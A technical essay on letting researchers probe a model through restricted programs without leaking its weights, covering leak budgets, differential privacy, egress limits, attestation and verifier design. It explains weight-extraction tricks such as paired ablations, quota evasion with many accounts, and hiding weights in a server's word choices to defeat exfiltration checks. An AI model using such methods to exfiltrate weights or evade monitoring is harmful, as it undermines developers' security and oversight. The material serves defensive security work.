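Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared the two approaches on small image classifiers. They first recovered what they could of the weights, with help from gradients, hidden activations and some of the true parameters, then used the model's predicted labels to reconstruct the rest. The copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of predictions, but did better than plain distillation on three measures. The team also explains that two networks with different weights can make the same predictions, so a high rate of agreement isn't evidence that anyone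 has recovered the parameters.

A stolen copy of the weights immediately has all the original's abilities, including any that the developer's safeguards normally suppress. A model distilled from the original's outputs has to be trained and is often weaker, but its maker needs only the kind of access that paying customers have. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues left open whether stealing part of a model's weights is more dangerous than distilling the model.

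In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. That September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), a US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

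A restricted language can't prevent distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the original, because the original's answers can already serve as training data. But the language could make distillation more effective. Activations show how the original represents each token, in addition to its output, and word scores show the likelihood it assigned to every alternative word. Exporting activations in bulk to train a sparse autoencoder would also provide data for training a student, which is another reason to train the autoencoder where the model runs.

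### Operations ranked by what they disclose

The following list ranks operations from most to least revealing. The ranking is a judgement based on these calculations and experiments, and it assumes the program can return its results in full.

| Operation | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| Read weights or multiply weight matrices | The weights or their products, with little or nothing to solve |
| Apply a linear layer to a chosen vector | One column of its matrix per run |
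| Take gradients across a linear layer | One row of its matrix per gradient |
| Read both sides of a linear layer | The whole matrix, after about as many tokens as the layer has inputs |
| Read the stream before the first layer | In many models, one stored list of weights per distinct token |
| Read all word scores | The model's width and its output matrix up to a change of basis, or the matrix itself if the program can also read the final vector |
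| Read attention patterns and the vectors entering the head | Equations for the product of the query and key weights |
| Apply a feed-forward block to chosen vectors | An approximate copy of the block, after thousands to millions of queries |
| Read and write at points many layers apart | The model's width and material for distillation; full extraction has worked only on small networks |
| Return one number, such as a probe's score | One equation per run, which may be as revealing as a single weight |
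| Return the top few words or generated text | A few bits about the weights per word, and material for distillation |

Small results come near the bottom because each one reveals little, but a program can use any of the operations above them before it returns anything. A single number returned from a linear layer may be a weight, while one from a probe on ordinary prompts probably gives an attacker almost no useful information.

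Two programs can also together reveal weights that neither reveals alone. One might set a neuron to 0 and return part of the residual stream, and another might set it to 1 and return the same part. Each looks like a routine ablation, but subtracting one result from the other gives the neuron's outgoing weights.

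## Bounding what results reveal

A checker that judges each program separately would accept both ablations that together reveal a neuron's weights. A developer can guard against such combinations by tracking every value that depends on the weights and limiting the total amount of that information that leaves the server. This works even if the developer can't tell which results an attacker would find useful.

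### Tracking what comes from the weights

Information-flow analysis labels every variable in a program according to how secret it is. Dorothy Denning developed the standard approach in the 1970s. With two labels, public and secret, information may flow from public variables to secret ones but not the other way. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned Denning's analysis into typing rules that a verifier can check before a program runs. Simplified, two of the rules are:

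- A program may copy a secret value only into a secret variable.
- After a test on a secret value, both branches may change only secret variables.

The second rule is for leaks like this one:

```text
if weight > 0 then
    result = 1
else
    result = 0
```

Anyone who sees `result` learns the weight's sign, even though no line copies the weight into `result`. Positions in an array can leak information too. In an example from *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, a program fills an array with zeros, writes a 1 at a secret position, and then recovers the position by searching for the 1. A tensor language would therefore have to treat a whole tensor as secret once a program uses a secret number to choose where to write in it.

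Volpano and colleagues proved that any program that follows their rules satisfies non-interference: changing the secret inputs never changes the public outputs, as long as the program finishes. Almost no interpretability experiment has this property, because activations, word scores and generated words all depend on the secret weights. The three-neuron program returns only the number of one predicted word, but the rules would reject it because a model with different weights might have predicted a different word. They would reject an ordinary chatbot for the same reason.

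The labels are still useful for other secrets. A researcher's result should be the same whatever other users typed, so a developer can demand full non-interference between users. For the weights, the labels show which values are restricted. A researcher can freely get back a steering vector they supplied, but anything the model computed has to pass through a release function first.

### Deciding what a program may release

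Declassification is a deliberate, rule-governed release of information derived from a secret. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens, and when. A developer might let a program release one probe score per prompt (what), only through the `release` function (where), and only after a quota check (when).

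It is harder to restrict who controls what is released. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record up to four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase. The policy doesn't fix which four, so an attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect the whole number. Similarly, if each run may reveal one weight, a researcher can ask for a different weight each time and collect them all. A standard called robust declassification requires that someone who manipulates the system learn no more than someone who only watches. A restricted language can't fully meet this standard, because researchers have to choose their own prompts, vectors and hook points.

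Another standard, delimited release, lists the expressions that a program may reveal and forbids it from revealing anything more. If the list contains only a probe's score on a prompt x, the rule for any two sets of weights θ and θ′ is:

if score(θ, x) = score(θ′, x), then result(θ) = result(θ′)

This would catch a program that hides an extra weight in the last digits of its result, but it doesn't limit what the listed expressions reveal. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that under this definition, a program that may release a reversible function of a secret may also release the secret. For example, permission to release an activation multiplied by an invertible matrix is also permission to release the activation.

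### A limit in bits

A simpler approach is to count the possible results. Suppose an attacker gives each possible set of weights w a probability p(w). Before seeing any result, the attacker's best single guess is right with probability

V = the largest p(w)

A deterministic program always returns the same result for the same weights. After seeing result o, the attacker can rule out all weights that would have produced something else, and guesses the likeliest of those left. Averaged over all results, the chance of being right is

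V(after) = the sum, over every possible o, of the largest p(w) among weights that produce o

Each term in the sum is at most V. If the program has at most 2ᵏ possible results, then

V(after) ≤ 2ᵏ × V

so the program leaks at most k bits. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring leaks this way, as the change in min-entropy, which is log₂(1/V). He proved that if all secrets are equally likely, the leak is exactly the logarithm of the number of possible results.

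If the toy model's twelve weights take up one byte each, there are 2⁹⁶ possible models. A program that reports only whether "ran" scores higher than "sat" after "cat" has two possible results. Seeing the result can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing all the weights, from one in 2⁹⁶ to one in 2⁹⁵.

Smith chose min-entropy because the more familiar Shannon entropy can understate a serious leak. In a version of his example, a program holds a random 800-bit secret. It returns the whole secret if the last three bits are all 0, and otherwise returns 1, so an attacker learns everything one time in eight. The leak is only about 100 bits on average when measured with Shannon entropy, but about 797 bits when measured with min-entropy.

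*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) explains that the limit of k bits applies whatever the attacker believed beforehand, and even if the attacker wants only part of the secret or an approximate copy. It still applies if the program adds random noise. The paper also proves that the limit covers secrets the program never uses but that are correlated with the one it does use. For example, the training data shaped the weights, so a program that releases k bits about the weights can't leak more than k bits about the training data.

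A developer has to count everything the researcher can observe. A 64-byte result can reveal at most 512 bits. If a run can also end in one of four ways and take any of 1,000 distinguishable lengths of time, the limit rises to about 524 bits.

### A budget for a trillion-parameter model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at two bytes each. These are the most that various releases could reveal:

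| Data released | Size | Share of the weights' size |
|---|---|---|
| A million 64-bit results | 8 MB | 0.0004% |
| A trained sparse autoencoder | 4 GB | 0.2% |
| Activations for training one probe | 20 GB | 1% |
| Activations for training a sparse autoencoder | 10 TB | 500% |

A million results is a lot of research, but even if every one contained part of the weights, an attacker would get only one 250,000th of the model. Results from honest research would reveal far less. A limit of 10 TB, however, is five times the size of the weights, so it wouldn't prevent an attacker from copying all of them.

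The percentages make large releases look safer than they are, because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16, then repaired it with a little further training. Its accuracy on MMLU fell by only 1.6%. Their results suggest that larger models may compress by a factor of 100 or more, though for the largest model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test how well a repaired model worked.

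At these rates, a usable copy of the trillion-parameter model might take up 125 GB, or even 20 GB. The activations for training a single probe would be as large as the whole compressed model. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the weights directly. A submitted program would first have to recover the weights through permitted operations, and limits on memory and computation would make that harder. But rounding a recovered weight to one of a few values takes almost no computation, so a developer should assume an attacker can do it.

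Setting the budget as a share of the smallest useful copy would be safer. One percent of 20 GB is 200 MB, enough for 25 million 64-bit results. That would still support many experiments that return scores, but not exporting raw activations.

### Small leaks that matter

Some secrets are worth much more per bit than the weights as a whole. Alvim and colleagues describe a system that holds 1,000 random 10-bit passwords and reveals one of them. The leak is only 10 bits out of 10,000 and barely helps an attacker who wants all the passwords, but an attacker who needs only one account goes from a one-in-1,024 chance to certainty. In a language model, the width of the residual stream takes only about 14 bits, and a short password in another user's prompt takes perhaps 50. A budget of 200 MB can't protect either, so the developer has to keep the program from accessing them.

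A bit limit also does little to stop people from copying a model's behaviour, since distillation uses ordinary answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how much a stronger model can help a weaker one using only ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model, drafted an answer to a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about it. The stronger Claude Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its draft. Of the answers that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, this method corrected between 23% and 72% on easier benchmarks and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

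The ten bits account for only part of these results. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the easier benchmarks. On one set of school mathematics problems, for example, it corrected 19% by itself and 23% with help from Opus. Opus could also see the correct answer while replying. The experiment still shows that a few bits can help someone who already has a decent model.

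### Repeated queries and multiple accounts

If each run has at most 2ᵏ possible results, then n runs have at most 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences of results and leak at most nk bits. This is true even when the researcher uses each result to choose the next experiment (adaptive querying).

Adaptive queries can help an attacker get close to the limit. Suppose a weight has 65,536 possible values and the program may return only yes or no. Asking whether the weight equals a particular value usually rules out just that value, so 16 such questions identify the weight only if one of the guesses is right. Asking whether the weight is above the middle of the remaining values rules out half of them, so 16 such questions always find it. Smith noted that his measure assigns one bit to both kinds of question, even though long sequences of them reveal very different amounts. A developer who can't predict which questions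 a researcher will ask should count every answer as a full bit.

Collusion defeats quotas that apply only to individuals. If each account may collect 8 MB, 2,500 accounts can together collect 20 GB. The accounts may belong to separate people who share their results, or to one person using false names. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker would create many fake accounts. The developer therefore needs a pooled quota, which counts everything that anyone has learned from the same weights. A version of the model with slightly different weights should share the quota, because a thief could combine results from both.

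The pooled count should never reset while the weights are worth stealing, because a developer can't take back results that researchers already have. But a pooled quota lets one careless or hostile researcher use up everyone's share, so individual quotas are worth keeping too.

### How release rules compare

Most release rules work well against carelessness but can't stop a determined attacker by themselves:

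| Rule | What it helps prevent | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Release only summary statistics | Bulk export of activations | Compare summaries of overlapping sets |
| Round every result | Weights hidden in extra digits | Spread a weight over several results |
| Keep trained probes and autoencoders on the server | Weights hidden in a large trained model | Send information out through scores |
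| Limit each user | One account collecting a lot | Use more accounts |
| Limit all users together | A large total leak | Spend the budget on the most valuable bits |
| Have a person review each release | Large or unexplained outputs | Make a weight look like a probe score |

Averages offer little protection because the researcher chooses what goes into them. In the toy model, the average starting stream for "cat" and "dog" is (1.5, 1.5). For "cat", "cat" and "dog", it is (1.33, 1.67). Three times the second average minus twice the first gives (1, 2), the stored list for "cat". Requiring a minimum number of prompts wouldn't help, because the researcher can repeat a prompt as often as necessary.

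Rounding each result to fewer bits makes the budget last longer. A probe score with only 16 possible values uses 4 bits instead of 64, so 200 MB is enough for 400 million scores. But a program can still return a 16-bit weight as four rounded results, so the developer should not treat rounding as a separate defence.

Keeping trained models on the server saves much more of the 200 MB budget. A 4 GB sparse autoencoder would use twenty times that budget, and nobody could tell by looking whether some of its numbers were the studied model's weights. If the autoencoder stays on the server, the researcher can refer to it by a label and release only the names and strengths of a few active features. The developer should treat the autoencoder's parameters as secret too, because a later program could otherwise output them.

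Human reviewers can ask why an experiment needs a large output, and they may notice a program that sets one neuron to 0 and then to 1, but they can't tell whether a single number is a weight. Reviewing the code along with the result is better, but people could not keep up with AI agents. For results that are too sensitive to export, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing them to a few members of an audit team on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise them. The summary also needs a length limit, because it can contain hidden data.

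### Languages built for confidential data

Researchers who study medical records have a similar problem, because they need results from data they aren't allowed to see. Several languages and platforms built for such data contain parts that a model developer could reuse.

PINQ, which Frank McSherry of Microsoft presented in 2009, lets analysts write ordinary-looking database queries. The data's owner sets a privacy budget, each query uses some of it, and PINQ blocks further queries once it runs out. The owner doesn't have to read the queries. Fuzz, a language that Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce presented in 2010, works out how much of a privacy budget a query would use before the query runs. Its type system calculates how much one person's record could change the result, just as a tensor verifier can calculate the maximum size of an output.

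Airavat, also from 2010, runs unchecked code over large datasets. The code must declare the range of its output values, and Airavat replaces any value outside that range with one inside it. Trusted software then sums the values and adds random noise. A release function could similarly require a program to declare that it will output "one integer from 0 to 15" and replace anything else, without analyzing how the program computed its answer.

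These systems also show how a budget can fail. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (2011) described queries that run for longer, or use more of their budget, when a particular person is in the data. An analyst could use the delay or the remaining budget to learn whether that person was present, whatever answer the query returned. The paper's version of Fuzz gives each step a fixed amount of time. The system waits if a step finishes early and uses a default value if it runs late. A model developer could apply the same idea by setting a fixed duration for each run and deducting the largest possible output from the budget in advance, even if the run fails.

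DataSHIELD, a system for analysing health data held by several institutions, separates functions that create a new object on the server, where it stays, from functions that return a summary. By default, it blocks tables in which any cell describes fewer than three people, and statistical models with too many parameters for the number of people. An interpretability language could likewise separate functions that keep an activation on the server from functions that release a score.

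OpenSAFELY applies more human oversight. Researchers write code using dummy data, and the platform runs it on the health records of patients in England. The researchers never see individual records, the platform keeps a public log of the code that runs, and trained staff check the results before release. The use of dummy data closely resembles the proposal that auditors develop their tests on a mock model. But OpenSAFELY's staff have clearer signs of danger to look for, such as a count of two patients, while no comparable sign distinguishes a dangerous probe score from a harmless one.

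### Why differential privacy doesn't hide weights

PINQ, Fuzz and Airavat use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means the results look almost the same with or without any one person's data. A program that counts people with diabetes can add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε to the count, because one person changes the count by at most 1. If ε is 0.1, the noise is around 10, which hardly matters if the true count is 50,000.

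Differential privacy works for data about people because researchers want to learn about the population, and only each person's data has to stay secret. In a model, the overall pattern of the weights is itself the secret. If a developer treats each weight as a record, differential privacy hides the exact value of any one weight, but the guarantee weakens for groups, and for k weights the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε at 0.1 and 1,000 weights, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to give any meaningful protection. Hiding exact values also does little to prevent theft, since a copy with a small error in each weight may work perfectly well.

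The developer could instead treat the whole model as one record. Then a result would have to look almost the same for any two models, so the researcher would learn almost nothing about the one under study. Suppose a probe's score lies between −1 and 1. Replacing the model could change the score by 2, so at ε = 0.1 the noise would have a typical size of 20. Averaging over a million prompts wouldn't reduce the noise needed, because the same weights produce the score for every prompt. In a medical database, by contrast, averaging over more people reduces the influence of each one.

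A developer could choose a much larger ε and add less noise, but attackers can often average away small amounts of noise, as Hasan and Vassilev did when they copied feed-forward blocks. Differential privacy still works well for protecting other users' data. If an experiment averages activations over thousands of customers' conversations, differential privacy can hide whether any one conversation was included.

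### Limiting all traffic from the server

The release function can enforce a budget only while it works correctly. An attacker who breaks out of the worker process and takes over the server can bypass the release function. An egress limit enforced by separate network equipment still restricts how much data can leave. As Rinberg and colleagues put it in their 2026 paper on compression, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB.

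Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave a system, among its defences against the theft of weights. The company introduced the safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Because the weights are so large, copying them out would create unusual traffic that security systems could block. Anthropic called the egress controls preliminary in its announcement. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

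Low limits on outgoing data are difficult for a commercial service because companies often need to send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. At 200 GB a day, an attacker who controlled all the outgoing traffic could remove 2 TB of weights in ten days, or a 20 GB compressed copy in under two and a half hours. Research programs should therefore run on separate machines with their own connection. If that connection carried 1 MB a day, enough for 125,000 64-bit results, removing the compressed copy would take about 55 years.

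Rinberg and colleagues also compressed text from chatbots to about a tenth of its original size, and weights are generally harder to compress. A company could therefore send ordinary users compressed answers and lower their limits accordingly. The researchers propose stricter limits for more capable models, with the strongest sending only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model that writes the text. A developer could apply the same principle to research budgets, although stronger models are also likely to be the ones auditors most need to study.

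Other defences look for weights hidden in normal traffic. An attacker who controls a server can encode data in the choice of words in its answers while the text still reads naturally. The 2025 paper on verification proposes having a trusted server regenerate each answer with the same random numbers and compare the words. The two servers' answers can differ slightly for innocent reasons, such as rounding, so an attacker can still hide a little data. For a 1 TB model, the paper estimates that the checks would extend the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200 days.

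In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) combine evidence from many answers so that small deviations add up. They conclude that such checks can limit the hidden channel but not remove it, because a server has to return something. Some attacks that sent a few hundredths of a bit per word or word piece escaped detection over 250 answers. That rate may be too slow to steal a whole model, but it is enough to leak a small secret.

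These checks don't stop an approved program from revealing weights, which is the main problem with a restricted language. The 2025 paper excludes cases in which a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. If an approved program returns a weight, the trusted server will run the same program, get the same weight, and find nothing wrong. Repeating the run can show that nobody tampered with the result, but the developer still needs a budget for what the program may return.

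How strict these limits should be depends on the expected attacker. A 2024 report from the research organisation RAND defined five security levels that companies and researchers still use. The first protects against amateurs, the third against criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Rinberg and colleagues designed their verification scheme to help developers move from the third level to the fourth, which protects against standard operations by leading cyber powers. At the higher levels, a developer has to assume that an attacker may already control some of the machines, and can't rely on the release function alone.

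### Enclaves and attestation

The processor encrypts the memory of a secure enclave, so that even the machine's administrator can't normally read it. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
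3. The outside party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it has reviewed.
4. If they match, the outside party sends its data or decryption keys.

A developer who rents computers could use attestation to keep the weights from the cloud company, by sending the weights' decryption key only to an enclave that runs the approved verifier and release function. Attestation also lets an auditor send a test that the developer can't read, and so can't train the model to pass. If the signed report includes a fingerprint of the weights, the auditor can confirm that two experiments used the same model, and that it is the model the developer sells. The fingerprint might be 256 bits, far too short to reveal the weights.

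Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is safe. If the reviewed software has a bug that lets a program return the output matrix, the enclave will run that program and send the matrix out. The language, the verifier and the budget therefore have to be just as strict inside an enclave as outside.

The hardware can also fail. In 2025, TEE.fail recovered secret keys, including some used for attestation, by connecting equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory of up-to-date servers. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a fairly small risk for a developer who owns a well-guarded data centre. The risk is bigger for an auditor, because the developer has that access and could use a stolen key to forge a report about which model the auditor had tested.

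## What each restriction costs in research

A developer can put the same release budget behind a two-function interface or a full Python interpreter. The choice of language determines which experiments researchers can write and how much the developer can find out about a program before running it. Five designs cover most of the range:

- A fixed menu of calls, such as "read the residual stream at layer 16". The researcher's own code runs elsewhere, as with Tinker.
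- Declarative configurations, which combine components and interventions from the developer's lists.
- A tensor graph with a closed set of operations and no branches or loops.
- Bounded bytecode, which adds conditions and loops with a fixed maximum number of iterations.
- Python in a sandbox.

### Six experiments in five designs

The comparison below is based on analyzing the designs, not testing them. It assumes that the developer allows the hook points each experiment needs.

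| Experiment | Menu | Configuration | Tensor graph | Bounded bytecode | Sandboxed Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe | If there is a call for it | From a list of probe types | Simple probes in one request | Yes | Yes |
| Patch across two prompts | If there is a call for it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steer during generation | With a constant vector | With a constant vector or a listed trigger | Yes, but can't stop early | Yes, up to a token limit | Yes |
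| Compute gradient attributions | If there is a call for it | If the format covers gradients | Yes, with a gradient operation | Yes, with a gradient operation | Yes |
| Train a sparse autoencoder | Developer's method only | Developer's methods, with other settings | One training step per request | Yes, up to a step limit | Yes |
| Analyse a weight matrix | Fixed summaries | Fixed summaries | Any listed operations | Any listed operations, repeated if necessary | Yes |

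A graph without loops can build a simple probe by averaging the activations of two labelled groups separately and using the difference between the averages as the probe's coefficients. If the researcher wants to improve the coefficients over many passes through the data, each pass needs a separate request.

Conditional steering is possible without an `if`. The graph compares the probe's score with a threshold, which gives 1 or 0, and multiplies the steering vector by the result:

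h ← h + s v, where s = 1 if w · h > 3, and s = 0 otherwise

If the server reruns the graph for every generated token, the graph steers the model in the same places as a Python program with an `if`. The graph can keep a running average across tokens only if the developer adds an operation for that.

The lack of loops causes the most trouble when training a sparse autoencoder. With 500 million activations in batches of 4,096, training takes about 122,000 steps. At 40 operations per step, a graph with a node for every operation would have 4.9 million nodes. The server could keep the autoencoder between requests and run one step per request, but half a second of network delay each time would add about 17 hours. Bytecode with a bounded loop needs only one request, and the verifier can calculate in advance how much computation it will need. Training an autoencoder with two billion parameters takes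 about 12 billion arithmetic operations per activation, or 6 × 10¹⁸ in total. One modern data-centre GPU could do that in a few hours, though running a large model to produce the activations takes much longer.

Studying a weight matrix depends more on permission to read it than on the choice of language. The language still matters for some summaries, such as eigenvalues, because the algorithms that compute them repeat a calculation until the result converges. A graph would need a built-in operation to compute these summaries.

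Researchers who use a menu also have to wait for the developer to add new methods. When the Jacobian lens appeared in 2026, for example, they would have needed a new call, while anyone with a graph language that supported gradients could have written the method themselves.

Configurations are a little more flexible, but making them too flexible turns them into a programming language. Some formats allow templates, small expressions that the server evaluates. NVIDIA first converts the values that a remote template can use into plain data, because richer Python objects would make it easier to escape the sandbox.

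The designs also differ in what they ask of the developer:

| Design | What the developer can prove before running | Trusted base | Remaining disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Each call is valid and within its limits | Smallest: the code behind each call | Everything the calls return, including any activations the researcher needs |
| Configuration | Every component and intervention is on a list | Small: also the configuration reader and the intervention library | Results of the listed interventions |
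| Tensor graph | Every read, write, shape, cost and output size | Medium: also the graph checker and a kernel for each operation | Anything the operations can calculate, up to the output limit |
| Bounded bytecode | Maximum cost and output size, and a range for each calculated position | Larger: also the verifier and interpreter | The same, plus what running time and errors reveal |
| Sandboxed Python | Very little | Largest: also the Python interpreter, its libraries and the operating system's isolation | The same as for bytecode, plus any route out that the sandbox misses |

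A simple interface can disclose more data than a complicated one. Suppose a researcher wants to patch activations at 80 layers of a model whose residual stream is 10,000 numbers wide. If the only relevant calls on the menu return activations and write them back, the researcher must download 80 activations of 20 KB each, or 1.6 MB per pair of prompts. A graph that runs next to the model can instead return 80 scores of two bytes each, or 160 bytes per pair. A download limit of 200 MB would allow 125 pairs with the menu and 1.25 million with the graph.

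### Control flow and what a checker can prove

General loops and conditions limit what any checker can find out about a program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a program in a general-purpose language has a given property. The proof covers every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

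Returning a weight is a property of this kind. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever returns the model's first weight. Someone could take any program P and build a new one around it:

```text
run P and ignore its result
return the first weight
```

The new program returns the weight only if P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

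Rice's theorem is about what a program does, not how it is written, so a checker can easily tell whether a program contains an instruction to read a weight matrix. A verifier can also prove that some programs are safe, but the theorem is why verifiers for general-purpose languages reject other safe programs.

Bounded loops avoid Turing's problem because every program finishes. In practice, they let a verifier prove limits on time and memory, but not that a result keeps the weights secret. A checker could in principle prove secrecy by running the program on every possible input and set of weights, but even the toy model has 2⁹⁶ possible sets of weights, far too many to try.

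Researchers lose little by giving up unbounded loops. "Train until the error stops falling" becomes "train for at most 200,000 steps, and stop early if the error stops falling". But the verifier has to reserve computing time for all 200,000 steps, even if training usually stops after 50,000. The developer could return the unused time to the researcher's quota, but the amount returned would reveal when training stopped, which could carry up to 18 bits of information.

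Restricting calculated hook points limits research more. A verifier can accept a program that chooses a layer during the run only if the researcher has permission to read every layer the program might choose. A researcher with permission for three layers would have to name each one in the program.

### Hook points, outputs and disclosure

Restricting loops does nothing to limit what a program reveals through the places it can read. This program has no loops or conditions:

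```text
0  r0 = READ   layers.16.down_proj.weight
1       SAVE   r0
```

A program can release a whole matrix of weights even if a verifier can work out everything it will do. A sandboxed Python program might run complicated loops for an hour, but if it can return only "yes" or "no", at a fixed time, it reveals at most one bit as long as the sandbox holds.

A developer has to decide how much control flow to allow and, separately, how many hook points and how much output to allow. More control flow makes programs harder to verify and gives attackers more chances to break out. More hook points and larger outputs reveal more about the weights, even if the programs are simple. A graph language with access to every component could therefore be very safe for the host machine but terrible for keeping the model secret.

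Some hook points can't be made safe without preventing the experiments that use them. A researcher who measures what a neuron adds to the residual stream has also copied its output weights. To prevent this, the developer could let programs switch neurons off but read the stream only several layers later. Researchers could still test whether a neuron affects the model's answer, but they could no longer directly measure what it adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap's work on the meaning of individual neurons would be much harder under that rule.

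Limiting output size usually hinders research less than removing hook points, because many experiments end in a few numbers anyway. The exception is when the result is a large object. A 200 MB limit would let researchers export 10,000 linear probes, which is plenty for most projects, but not even one sparse autoencoder.

### What happened when eBPF users met a strict verifier

Linux's eBPF has already faced much of what a restricted language for models might face. People first used it to write small packet filters, and now use it to write large programs for storage, networking and scheduling. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu et al., 2023) describes how Linux's developers responded to demands for more flexibility.

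One response was to make the verifier more capable. The verifier has grown since its introduction in 2014. Support for calls between eBPF functions alone added 500 lines of code. The other response was to add helper functions, ordinary kernel functions that an eBPF program may call. Linux 5.18 had 249 of them, and developers were adding about 50 every two years. The paper calls them "escape hatches" because they let programs do things that the verifier wouldn't allow or that eBPF can't express.

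The verifier doesn't check the code inside a helper. About a third of the helpers called at least 500 other kernel functions. Jia and colleagues counted 40 security-related bugs that developers fixed in 2021 and 2022, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helpers.

The team also used helpers to break two of the verifier's guarantees. One program crashed the kernel by passing a helper data that contained an invalid pointer, because the verifier didn't check the data's contents. Another ran for 800 seconds by nesting calls to a helper that runs loops, and the team calculated that a similar program could run for millions of years. A verifier for tensor programs could fail in the same way if the developer added a `train_autoencoder` operation and the verifier counted it as a single fast instruction.

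Strict verifiers also take up programmers' time. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 changes that programmers made to get past the eBPF verifier in three popular projects. The original program was safe in every case. The most common fix, in 27 of the 72, was to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. Programmers also often had to rewrite code so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier would accept.

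For example, BMC speeds up Memcached, a system for storing frequently used data in memory. Its developers designed it as two eBPF programs but had to split them into seven and limit how much data the programs could handle. When the verifier rejects a program, the error message refers to the bytecode, so programmers may struggle to find the source line that caused the problem.

Rex replaces the verifier with the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Programmers may use only Rust's safe features, and a small runtime system stops programs that take too long or use too much stack memory. Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC, originally 513 lines of C, in 326 lines of Rust, and the new version handled slightly more requests per second. They chose the example and wrote the new version themselves, so other programs may benefit less. The 72 changes they found also don't show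 how often the verifier rejects a safe program, because they searched specifically for changes that dealt with verifier problems.

A model developer who takes the Rex approach with outsiders' programs would still have to run them in a separate process without the weights. Rex is designed to catch mistakes by trusted administrators, not attacks. It also requires trusting the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier.

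It may also be possible to keep a verifier but depend on it less. The prototype in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) reduces the trusted code by a factor of 4.5 and slows programs by 1.2% on average.

Tensor programs should cause fewer wrong rejections than kernel programs. A developer can reduce the frustration further by checking code as researchers write it. An error such as "Line 3 reads number 5,490, but the stream has only 4,096 numbers" is more useful than one about a register.

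### A small core with reviewed extensions

A developer can give different researchers different permissions and change them over time. The first version could let programs read the residual stream, add vectors to it, patch activations between prompts, and return scores or a few top words. An automatic verifier would approve these programs in a fraction of a second. Researchers who needed something else could propose a new operation, and the developer's engineers would review it once and make it available to others.

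Shevlane describes how OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 similarly classified uses as generally safe, forbidden, or decided case by case. A developer could sort operations the same way. It might automatically allow averaging activations, forbid reading a weight matrix, and review requests to take gradients across several layers.

The growth of eBPF's helpers shows how adding operations to a restricted language can go wrong. Each addition may look reasonable alone, but users can combine operations to reveal weights, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty operations form 190 pairs, while the 217 in the early version of NNsight form 23,436. Reviewers should therefore test each new operation alongside the existing ones and remove operations that nobody uses.

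Vetted researchers could have wider rights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) consider accrediting evaluators as part of securing evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. Accreditation and contracts give researchers reasons not to misuse what they learn, which can justify giving them access to more hook points or larger results. These measures don't prevent accidents or stolen accounts, so vetted users' programs should still have to pass the verifier, and their results should still count towards the pooled quota.

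### How much research can do without the weights

Soon after Tinker launched, some AI safety researchers argued that interfaces like it could support most, perhaps the vast majority, of machine-learning research inside AI companies without giving researchers access to the weights of powerful models. They guessed that about 90% of researchers who fine-tune models at leading companies use scripts that run on machines holding the weights. Such a script can copy the weights or run the model without leaving a record. Moving most of this work to an interface would help even if a tenth of researchers still needed direct access, because the company could watch them more closely. The same argument applies to AI agents that do research for the company.

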